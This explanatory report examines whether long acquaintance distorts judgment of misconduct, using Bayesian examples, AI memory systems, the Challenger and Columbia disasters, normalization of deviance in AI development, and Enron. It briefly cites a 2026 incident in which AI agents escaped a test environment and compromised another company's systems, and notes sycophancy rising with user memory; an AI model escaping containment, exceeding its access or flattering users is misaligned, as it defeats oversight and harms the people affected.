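# Does long acquaintance blind observers to misconduct? Familiarity, normalized deviance and loyalty in people and in AI with long memory

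## The question, and how a long record should change a judgment

People who have dealt with the same employer, client or colleague for many years know things that a newcomer cannot. But long acquaintance also has a reputation for blinding people to misconduct. In the usual story of a fraud, insiders explain away the signs for years until someone new asks an obvious question. Accountants, sociologists and psychologists have studied whether long acquaintance deserves that reputation. The question now applies to AI assistants too, because some keep information about their users for years.

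Suppose a company's accounts office receives an invoice for a round sum, described only as "consulting". There is no purchase order, and the finance director has approved it himself. A clerk with ten years at the company remembers that he often approves things by hand at the end of a quarter and that the paperwork usually follows, so she pays it. A clerk who started last month asks who the supplier is. The veteran may understand how the company works, in which case her colleague's checks will waste time. But she may also have paid so many similar invoices that she no longer asks what they are for.

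In this report, the principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an employee, auditor or AI system acts, here the company and its finance director. A long-acquainted observer, such as the ten-year clerk, judges the principal's conduct after a long shared history, while a fresh observer, such as the new hire, has no such history. An AI system that has processed the company's invoices for three years and has notes on all of them would also be a long-acquainted observer.

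### Three distortions

If the veteran is wrong about the invoice, she could have gone wrong in at least three ways.

The clerk may not have looked very hard. Familiarity is the lower attention, greater trust or weaker reaction that comes from repeated contact, and it involves no wish to protect anyone. She skims the invoice as people skim a form they have filled in a hundred times, and the missing purchase order makes less of an impression on her than it would have in her first month.

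She may also have looked carefully and found nothing wrong because her idea of "wrong" has changed. This is normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard because nothing bad has yet followed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* traces the phrase's popularity to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it in a 1996 book to explain how NASA came to accept a known flaw in the space shuttle. Normalization changes the baseline, which is the standard against which an observer compares new conduct. A baseline can be a fixed rule ("no payment without a purchase order") or the principal's own recent conduct ("about what he usually sends us"). An office can drift from the fixed rule to recent conduct without anyone deciding to, and the invoice then looks ordinary even when she checks it carefully.

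Or she may have noticed that the invoice was odd but not wanted to make trouble for a man she has worked with for a decade. Loyalty is a motive to protect the principal. It can change what an observer believes, as when she talks herself into the innocent reading, or only how she acts on her beliefs.

Familiarity changes attention and reaction, normalization changes the baseline, and loyalty changes motives. In principle, a colleague could find out which one is at work. If the clerk is inattentive, asking her to look again should be enough. If her baseline has shifted, that won't help, but showing her the written rule might. If she is protecting the director, neither step should change her behavior. In real cases the three are harder to separate, because ten years in one office tend to produce them all at once.

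Professional rules draw these distinctions a little differently. The accountants' institute ICAEW (2026), in the code of ethics that took effect on 1 July, defines a "familiarity threat" as the danger that a long or close relationship with others will leave an accountant "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". Being too accepting is familiarity in the sense used here, while being too sympathetic is closer to loyalty. The code lists the wish to keep up a close personal relationship with a client's managers under self-interest, next to the fear of losing the client. The difference between familiarity and loyalty matters in practice because a checklist might help an accountant who has stopped noticing things but would do little for one who would rather not notice them.

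### How an AI system remembers

By itself, a language model carries nothing over from one encounter to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means that the developer's program has to resend the whole conversation with each new message for Claude to take the earlier messages into account. The developer can also insert earlier "replies" that Claude never wrote. A stateless model, one that answers with no record of earlier interactions, is about as fresh an observer as anyone could design, because it treats each invoice as the first.

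Everything a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself, has to fit in the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Windows have grown, and some now hold a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer window does not give a system storage that lasts between sessions, or a way to pick out the relevant items from months of history.

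For that a system needs long-term memory: information about past interactions that it stores outside the model and puts back into the model's input later. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, break the process into stages. The system turns raw conversations into units worth storing. It maintains the store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and updating old entries. When a new request comes in, it retrieves whatever seems relevant, often by searching for stored text of similar meaning, and adds that to the context window. Over time it condenses some memories and discards others. (Han and colleagues also cover methods that write memories into the model's own internal parameters, where people find them harder to inspect or delete.)

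In commercial products the stored material is mostly notes and summaries. In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT "saved memories", short facts that it recorded mainly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember that". A year later the company added a background process that builds a picture of the user from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduces the 2026 version, built for hundreds of millions of users and for histories that span several years. The process updates old entries, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Users can read a summary of what the system holds about them and correct or dismiss details. That is sensible for a travel assistant, but it also lets the user edit the record when the user is the principal whose conduct is in question. The record is also incomplete, as OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* says that ChatGPT does not remember every detail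 of past chats.

Models also summarize during a single long task. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, when a conversation reaches a set length (150,000 tokens by default), the model writes a summary and the interface drops everything before it. The default instruction asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The summary may well omit an invoice that the model queried in March and accepted in April. A developer could replace the instruction with one that preserves unexplained oddities. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that deal with the same user over a long period, describes the general problem. Methods that compress history to fit the context window lose information, some of which may matter later.

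### What the record is worth

How suspicious should the veteran clerk be? Probability theory gives a definite answer, provided that someone can supply the numbers. The tool is Bayes' rule, and the easiest version to use works with odds. A 2% probability of misconduct means 2 chances for and 98 against, or odds of 1 to 49. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states it, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds:

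posterior odds = prior odds × P(sign, if there is misconduct) ÷ P(sign, if there is none)

The prior odds are the odds before the observer considers the new sign. A base rate is a natural source for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor who starts from how common a disease is among patients of a given kind. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the sign would turn up if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. A sign with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. When several signs are independent, the observer can multiply their ratios.

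Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior probability that a company's finance director is stealing is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Over the years six independent warning signs appear, each three times more likely if he is stealing than if he is honest. Together they multiply the odds by 3 six times, or 729, which raises them to about 14.9 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Now take an observer who sees the same six signs but judges each one alone. The first sign raises her estimate from 2% to about 6%. Because 6% is still low, she reasonably concludes that the sign probably has an innocent explanation, dismisses it, and goes back to 2%. When the second sign arrives a year later, she does the same.

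| Signs seen so far | Odds, all signs kept | Probability, all signs kept | Probability, each sign judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 16% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 36% | 6% |
| 4 | 1.65 | 62% | 6% |
| 5 | 4.96 | 83% | 6% |
| 6 | 14.9 | 94% | 6% |

None of her six decisions looks foolish by itself, because at 6% an innocent explanation is much more likely. Her mistake is to discard the remaining suspicion each time, so after ten years she is no more suspicious than she was after the first odd invoice.

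A newcomer who arrives in time for only the last two signs has far less evidence. If he knows nothing in the director's favor, he might start from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each sign triples those odds, so he ends at even odds, or 50%. His estimate is much higher than that of the colleague who dismissed everything, though still well below that of the one who kept count.

There is some reason to doubt the newcomer's advantage, though. If the veteran had pooled only the last two signs, starting from her 2%, she would have reached 16%. The rest of the gap between them comes from his higher starting point, and whether that is an advantage depends on how common theft by finance directors is. If the true figure is 2%, a new hire who starts at 10% will wrongly suspect many honest directors. The veteran's lower prior may be justified by years of watching the man behave well. But if his record looks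 clean to her only because she dismissed each sign as it came, her prior is unfounded, because she is counting her own past verdicts as evidence for the next one.

### Keeping the evidence or keeping the verdict

Memory, then, helps an observer who keeps the evidence but harms one who keeps only past verdicts. The economics paper *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models this problem with an agent who wants to know which of two states of the world, A or B, is true. Some signals point to A, some to B, and some are ambiguous. An ideal reasoner would remember the ambiguous signals as ambiguous and give them no weight. The agent in the model instead reads each one as support for whichever state currently seems likelier, stores that reading, and forgets that the signal was ambiguous.

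In their worked example, the truth is A, and a clear signal is correct two times in three. One agent starts out 75% confident in A and another starts at 25%. Both see the same twelve events: three clear signals for A, two for B, five ambiguous signals and two occasions with no signal. The first agent counts all five ambiguous signals as evidence for A and ends above 99%. The second counts them as evidence for B and ends at about 2%. If both had ignored the ambiguous signals, they would have ended at about 86% and 40%, each closer to the truth than when they began. Fryer and colleagues prove that with enough ambiguous evidence, such agents can disagree forever, each growing more certain. In a version of the model with continuous signals, early evidence has a lasting and disproportionate effect, which suggests that a good first year in a working relationship could affect how people interpret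 the next nine.

The habit of going with the likelier state is close to the best policy for a single decision, because an agent who has to act today needs some interpretation of today's ambiguous signal. The clerk has to either pay the invoice or hold it. The harm comes later, when she treats her working guess as a fact about the past. In the model, agents who are patient enough can come close to the ideal if they don't always follow their prior in the early periods.

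Fryer and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which more than 600 people read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Going from one extreme of prior belief to the other shifted a person's interpretation of the same summaries by 0.8 of a standard deviation. On at least one of the two topics, more than half of the participants ended up further from the average belief than they had started. This is decent evidence that prior beliefs affect how people interpret ambiguous material. It is weaker evidence about clerks and directors, because the participants weren't judging anyone they knew and because, as the economists concede, the same responses could be rational given sufficiently elaborate prior beliefs.

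In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in AI agents, whose memory systems typically store one firm conclusion per observation. In their example, an agent's requests to an online service time out several times, and it stores "the service failed" when the real cause may have been a temporary limit on traffic. The agent then avoids the service, so it never gathers the observations that would correct the note. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error. Their alternative stores several candidate explanations, each with its own probability. When new evidence supports a candidate, its probability rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), where d is the strength of the evidence, and a ceiling of 0.99 keeps any explanation from becoming certain. The system had the best average scores on two standard tests, one of memory for long conversations and one of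 household tasks in a simulated environment. Neither test involved judging anyone's conduct, but a note such as "the director's invoices are fine" could prevent its own correction in the same way.

An innocent explanation should cancel a sign if someone has checked it. If the veteran telephoned the supplier about two of the six invoices, saw the contracts and confirmed that the work had been done, those two signs drop out, and the probability falls from 94% to 62%. If she cleared four of them, it falls to 16%. A verdict that rests on a check is worth keeping, along with a note of what the check was, such as "Queried, contract seen 3 May". If the note says only "Queried, fine", a clerk or language model reading it a year later can't tell whether anyone called the supplier.

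The other qualification is that the signs must be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's rule for multiplying ratios holds only if one sign makes the next no more likely, both when we assume that the director is honest and when we assume that he is not. Warning signs often aren't independent. If the company's new accounting software loses purchase orders, for example, six invoices without them amount to roughly one sign, and the right answer is back near 6%. If the six signs fall into three pairs, each with a common cause, the answer is 36%. An observer who treats every sign in a long file as independent can become nearly certain that an innocent man is guilty. In the software example, a clerk who was there when the program changed is the person most likely to know about it and avoid this mistake.

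### Where the distortions enter

Each of the three distortions affects a different part of the calculation.

Familiarity affects the likelihoods an observer assigns to the evidence. The tired observer either misses a sign altogether, which amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, or notices it and reacts too weakly. If she treats each sign as only 1.5 times as likely under misconduct when the correct figure is three, then after six signs she will put the probability of misconduct at 19% and see no great cause for alarm, even if she remembers every sign.

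Normalization changes the baseline, the bottom half of the ratio, which is the chance of seeing such a thing if nothing is wrong. Suppose a dishonest director would produce an odd invoice in 30% of months and an honest director in 10%, which gives the ratio of 3. After years of odd invoices, the office comes to believe that honest business here produces them in 30% of months too. The ratio is now 1, and no number of further invoices will move anyone from 2%. People who have checked the invoices and found them innocent have learned something about the company and are right to raise the 10% estimate, but it is an error to raise it by counting unexplained invoices as innocent.

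Loyalty in its simplest form changes whether an observer reports a friend, but not how likely she thinks misconduct is. It makes sense to report someone when the odds of misconduct exceed the harm of a false accusation divided by the harm of letting real misconduct continue. An observer who thinks the two errors equally bad will report once the probability passes 50%. One who thinks it twenty times worse to accuse an innocent friend needs odds above 20 to 1, so at 14.9 to 1 she will keep quiet even though she is 94% sure he is a thief. Some of that extra weight is legitimate, since false accusations do ruin people. Loyalty can also affect the beliefs themselves, for instance when someone looks hard for innocent explanations and never for guilty ones.

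Under the same rule, what the observer should do depends heavily on which options she thinks she has. It would be absurd to accuse the director over one odd invoice, but phoning the supplier may be justified. If the call costs a twentieth of what an undetected fraud would cost, it is worth making once the odds of fraud pass 0.05, and a single sign already raises them to 0.06.

### Two rival hypotheses

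One hypothesis is that long acquaintance helps observers recognize misconduct. They have seen more signs, have a better idea of what is normal for this principal, and know which oddities share a mundane cause, so they should catch more misconduct than fresh observers and raise fewer false alarms. The rival hypothesis is that the three distortions outweigh this extra knowledge, so a stranger who has seen two signs will judge better than a veteran who has seen six. ICAEW acknowledges both possibilities in a single sentence of its code, where understanding the client is "fundamental to audit quality" but long association with the client may create a familiarity threat. It therefore limits how long the association can last. A partner who leads the audit of a public interest entity, a category that includes listed companies, must normally step aside after seven years and stay away for five.

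The two hypotheses predict different effects from rotation, the practice of replacing an auditor or inspector after a set time. If acquaintance informs observers, the replacement should know less and miss things at first, but if it blinds them, the replacement should find problems that the predecessor overlooked. Both could be true at different stages, with judgment improving for a few years and then declining. Counts of violations alone will not settle the question, because an inspector who reports fewer on a fifth visit may have become lenient, or the site may have improved because of the first four.

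By the same arithmetic, memory should help an AI system, as long as it stores the invoices themselves and retrieves them together. If it stored only one-line conclusions, it would be like the clerk who starts again from 2%. An AI system has no lunches with the director to remember, but sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of sound judgment, could have an effect similar to loyalty. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy often increases when a model has a memory profile of the user. Unlike with people, researchers can give the same model the same invoice twice, once with ten years of records and once with none, and compare the answers.

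## NASA's acceptance of damage to the space shuttle

Vaughan based the phrase "normalization of deviance" on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. That year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to failed seals in a joint of the right booster rocket. Engineers had been finding damage to such seals since 1981, and NASA had kept flying the shuttle. The Commission's hearings and documents show, almost flight by flight, how people who knew the hardware well came to accept damage that nobody had expected.

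### The seal and its original standard

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. At each "field joint", where two segments met, two synthetic rubber rings (O-rings) kept the burning gas inside. The secondary ring backed up the primary one, and putty shielded both from the heat. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. According to the Commission, neither organization expected hot gas to reach the rings, let alone burn them.

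A test in 1977 raised early doubts about the joint. Thiokol filled a booster case with water and pressurized it to about one and a half times its working pressure. The designers had calculated that the joint would close, but the metal bent apart and opened a gap of up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed. The Commission could find no reply to either.

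By 1982 further tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might stop working as a backup once pressure built up. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so the program needed a waiver, and headquarters granted it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed it, remembered the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Many people at Marshall and Thiokol continued to treat the secondary ring as a working backup in nearly all circumstances, and some of their documents carried the old classification for years.

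### From surprise to acceptable risk

The first damage in flight occurred on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981. Hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint. In the flight readiness review before each launch, the contractors and then successive levels of NASA management certified that the shuttle was ready. Nobody mentioned the erosion at the top-level review for the third mission.

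After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol produced an analysis. It calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure. Marshall's staff therefore recorded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches", and headquarters agreed to fly with the possibility of some erosion. The working standard had gone from no contact with hot gas to no more than 0.090 inches of damage, with a margin of about 5%. (Later tests raised the amount a ring could lose to 0.125 inches.)

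The engineers also attributed the damage to the test that checked whether the rings sealed. Technicians blew air into the joint, and the air made holes in the putty through which hot gas could later reach the rings. Only one field joint had shown a problem in the first nine flights, but after NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, problems appeared on more than half of the missions. NASA kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. The decision was reasonable in itself, but it made frequent damage look like a known side effect of a safety check.

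In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Black soot had blown past the primary O-ring in two field joints, which engineers call blow-by, and heat had reached a secondary O-ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Marshall's 18-page briefing on the problem had been reduced to a single chart by the time it reached headquarters, and the chart did not mention temperature.

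On a flight that April, the primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the maximum calculated in the analysis, and gas also eroded the ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only to rings that sealed. He blamed the leak check, which had used a lower pressure on that joint, and had the pressure raised. He also imposed a "launch constraint", which required each later review to deal with the problem before the shuttle could fly, but he waived it six times in a row.

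By now some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and the company set up a task force. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. But in December his colleague Brian Russell listed 17 reasons for closing the erosion problem in the tracking system, with no fix yet found. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, someone entered the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

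### The teleconference of 27 January

Forecasters expected temperatures far below freezing the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers explained their concerns by telephone and fax, and the company recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a safety consultancy's review, notes that Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch.

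According to testimony to the Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and asked whether he should wait until April. Someone pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the risk.

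Thiokol then muted the line for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his vote. When the line reopened, Thiokol recommended a launch. A NASA manager asked for comments, and no one spoke up. Russell told Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) that he still regrets not telling NASA there was "a dissenting view here".

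Comparing all the earlier flights might have settled the argument. That night the managers compared only the flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and showed that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Challenger's O-rings were at about 31°F. These counts cover only the field joints, though. Nozzle joints had been damaged on many warm flights, which made the pattern harder to see then than it is now.

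### Gamblers or believers

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Michigan Public reports that Thiokol's $800 million contract was up for renewal that year and carried a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. The Commission also found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk over time, apparently because they "got away with it last time". Commission member Richard Feynman, a physicist, compared this to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the verdict was that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

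Diane Vaughan, who studied corporate misconduct, started from much the same view. She was looking for an organization that had broken rules. In a fortieth-anniversary interview, she told Columbia Magazine that the Commission's report made it look as if NASA had "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". Her book took about nine years. According to Aerossurance, she drew on 160 interviews by Commission investigators, her own interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material. She checked the three most controversial apparent violations against the rules in force at the time and found that all three complied. For instance, the commissioners had thought a "waiver" meant a manager had dismissed a requirement, but at NASA it was a formal procedure with paperwork and signatures.

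Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* argues that the launch was a mistake by people who believed it was safe. Her later chapter, *System Effects*, gives three causes that worked together.

The working groups that handled the joint developed a culture that normalized deviance. Many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so one more was not alarming. The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with joint damage would be followed by one without, which seemed to confirm the latest fix. Others were weak, because they came from rare conditions, such as record cold in Florida, that seemed unlikely to recur. Erosion eventually became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

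Production pressure, which Vaughan calls the "culture of production", made it normal to weigh safety against schedule and cost. NASA grounded the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not stop flying for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Her third cause is structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for data and analysis, so reviewers at each level tended to approve the conclusions of the level below.

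The Commission, like Vaughan, described a drift in which NASA and Thiokol responded to each round of damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. The two accounts differ on whether the managers knew they were gambling. Vaughan replied to Feynman, in a passage Aerossurance quotes, that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the analysis and the safe returns had convinced engineers as well as managers.

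The record of 1981 to 1985 mostly supports Vaughan. Engineers with no contract to protect repeatedly approved flights, and NASA's response to the cracked fuel duct suggests that it stopped when it saw a danger. Her claim that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion and its history is less secure. The Commission quotes the head of the astronaut office, John Young, calling the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", and it found that top shuttle officials had never heard of the launch constraint. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, wrote a book about untruthful behavior by some NASA and Thiokol staff. But according to Aerossurance's summary, that behavior came after the accident, and people who lie about a decision afterwards may well have believed in it when they made it.

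Normalization explains the final evening less convincingly. Lund had recommended against the launch, and half an hour later he supported it with little new evidence. A wish to please the customer is a simpler explanation than a shifted baseline. Lund gave a different explanation in his testimony to the Commission: "We have dealt with Marshall for a long time". In all those years Marshall had made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening Marshall wanted proof that it was not. Lund said he did not notice the reversal until days later. When NASA's managers objected so strongly, he wondered what he had missed. His account is some of the best evidence in the case that a long relationship can distort judgment, although he had good reason to prefer it to the explanation that Thiokol wanted to please a paying customer.

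### Columbia

Seventeen years later, in 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle. A piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, and the damaged shuttle broke up on reentry, killing its crew of seven. Foam had been coming off for years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) states that this may have happened on every mission. Foam came off the left bipod ramp on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam and doubted that it could have been the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan thinks the manager's predecessor might have said the same about the O-rings before 1986.

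The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" in which NASA had tolerated the foam without sufficient engineering justification. The finding fits Vaughan's 1996 warning that budget cuts were bringing back the old pressures, but it isn't an independent test of her theory. She worked on the Board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA volume, largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The history of foam strikes does not depend on her, but the judgment that the same process was at work in both accidents owes much to her. She told Columbia Magazine that people thanked her at a NASA lunch after the report came out, and that one woman said in tears, "I can't believe we did this again." Their recognition is some evidence for her theory, although employees have reasons to welcome a theory that spares individuals.

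Replacing managers did not stop NASA from accepting damage to the shuttle. After Challenger, NASA transferred the managers it held responsible, or they retired early. By 1996, Vaughan noted, few of the top administrators who had lived through the accident remained. Before Columbia, their successors accepted foam strikes much as the previous generation had accepted erosion. Vaughan attributes this to conditions that outlasted the staff, including safety offices still funded by the activities they were meant to oversee. So a newcomer is not automatically a fresh observer in the sense used here. Someone who joins an office where everyone regards foam strikes as routine can adopt that baseline within weeks, without having watched it change.

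### How much the case says about acquaintance

Long experience did not blind some engineers to the danger. Ebeling had spent nearly 25 years in solid rocket motors. He told the Commission that he had come from hydraulics, where seals were "very sacred", and that he had never accepted the industry's habit of exposing O-rings to heat. By late 1985 he thought that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. Ray, who had objected in 1977, was still disputing Thiokol's figures in 1984. Mulloy, who kept waiving the constraint, had joined the program only in November 1982, a year after the first erosion. These are only a handful of people, and tenure does not neatly separate those who objected from those who did not, since McDonald also opposed the launch after less than three years on the program. But Ebeling and Ray show that people with long memories can hold to the original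 standard after their organization has drifted away from it.

The engineers who objected to the launch had also come to accept some damage. Boisjoly testified to the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying "under normal circumstances", meaning within the range of past flights. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues asked NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the flight that had produced the black soot. They judged the launch against the shuttle's recent flights and objected because it would fall outside that range.

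Being further from the work did not reliably help either. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of erosion so far. The Commission judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next flight, but headquarters let the flights continue. The most useful outsider was probably George Morefield, an engineer at another contractor, who in 1984 compared the joint with that of the older Titan rocket. Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure, and he thought the shuttle's was more likely to fail. Morefield was also familiar with rockets, but he had Titan's record to compare with the shuttle's.

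The safe flights did provide some evidence of safety. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of such a run would have been only 8%, so the engineers had reason to doubt that the risk was that high. At 1 in 25 the chance is 38%, and at 1 in 100 it is 79%. The record therefore favored 1 in 100 over 1 in 25 by only about two to one, which is weak support for a decision that put seven lives at risk. And since none of those flights had been colder than 53°F, the record provided almost no evidence about the risk at 31°F. Each damaged ring also showed that the joint did not work as its designers had thought. People so often take a near miss only as reassurance that psychologists have studied the habit in the laboratory.

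Hindsight also limits what we can learn from the case, because everyone who has studied the O-rings knew which anomaly would turn out to matter. The shuttle had many others that engineers accepted and that never hurt anyone, so we can't estimate from one disaster how often accepting an anomaly is a mistake. On Vaughan's reading, accepting the O-ring damage was also not misconduct. The case is strong evidence that competent insiders can shift their own standards without noticing, but it cannot show that they do so more than newcomers would, or that they would excuse a dishonest colleague in the same way.

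### Do AI developers show the same pattern?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to the companies that build AI. It identifies four mechanisms in Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and argues that all four now operate at once among AI developers. First, competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a delay, so people who urge caution have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to. Second, each model released without a catastrophe makes the next release easier to justify. Third, safety teams' findings may never reach the people who decide on releases. Fourth, independent oversight is weak because the companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, and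 the expertise needed to check them builds up inside the same companies.

That last point is close to this report's question, since it suggests that the people best able to judge an AI developer are those who have worked there longest. But the evidence so far is mostly a resemblance, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, which is consistent with a slide in standards but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found normalization in every industry it covered, but the review dealt with applications of the concept, and researchers who set out to apply it were likely to find it. The paper also cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and compromised another company's systems.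 The incident shows that the danger is real, but showing normalization would require evidence that staff had seen smaller escapes before and had come to regard them as routine.

A deeper difference is that Thiokol and NASA began with a clear expectation, that no hot gas would reach the rings, and could measure each departure from it in thousandths of an inch. AI developers are writing their standards while they build the systems, and Barkett and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is an anomaly. Drift requires a prior standard, and the companies' published safety policies are the nearest substitute for one. Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on how these policies change. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information and make thresholds clearer or stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, their revisions should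 follow competitors' moves and make the language more permissive. The revision histories are public, so researchers could start now, although some cases will be hard to classify. For example, a company might loosen a rule in the week a rival releases a stronger model, but cite a new safety study as its reason. Researchers would then need to find out whether the study came before the decision.

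## Fraud cases in which insiders explained away the signs

Unlike the engineers who approved the shuttle's flights, observers of a fraud face someone who is trying to deceive them and can offer an innocent explanation for each sign as it appears. Long-time observers may be quicker to accept the explanation because they like the person or accepted the last one. They may also be harder to fool because they know how the business normally works. Well-known frauds include examples of both.

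### Enron and its auditor

Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with the company and made its profits look larger than they were. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited Enron for 16 years. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing.

Fastow's deals looked odd even on paper. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, a committee of Enron's board later found that Enron had bought back the assets in five of seven sales to the partnerships, sometimes within months. The partnerships claimed a profit on every deal, even when the assets seemed to have lost value. Some people at Andersen objected, including Carl Bass, a partner in its technical standards group, who disputed parts of the accounting. Andersen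 took him off the account in early 2001 after Enron complained about him.

That August, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the partnerships. She had been at Enron for eight years but had spent only two months in Fastow's division. She wanted independent lawyers and accountants to investigate. Enron instead gave the job to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had dealt with legal issues in the same transactions.

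The firm's report appears in Baird and Picker's *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (2002), a set of law school course materials. The lawyers had agreed with Enron not to second-guess Andersen's accounting advice. Apart from two Andersen partners, they interviewed only people who still worked at Enron. Enron and Andersen staff acknowledged that the accounting was "creative and aggressive", but no one thought it technically improper. Enron's former treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, had complained about Fastow's conflict of interest, but he told the lawyers he knew of no deal in which it had harmed the company. Watkins had heard only rumors of a handshake agreement that the partnerships would never lose money, and Fastow denied it. On 15 October, the day before Enron announced heavy losses, the lawyers advised against a wider investigation, though they worried about "bad cosmetics" if the story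 reached the press.

Each party relied on someone else's judgment. The lawyers relied on Andersen's approval of the accounts. Andersen told them that it had to rely on Enron for the business purpose of some deals and the value of the assets. The lawyers then wrote that Enron could take comfort from Andersen's audit opinion. An Enron director might have thought he had three independent assurances, but all of them depended heavily on what Fastow and his colleagues had said. Combining them as independent evidence would have been the same mistake as counting six invoices with a common cause as six separate signs, though this one would have reassured him.

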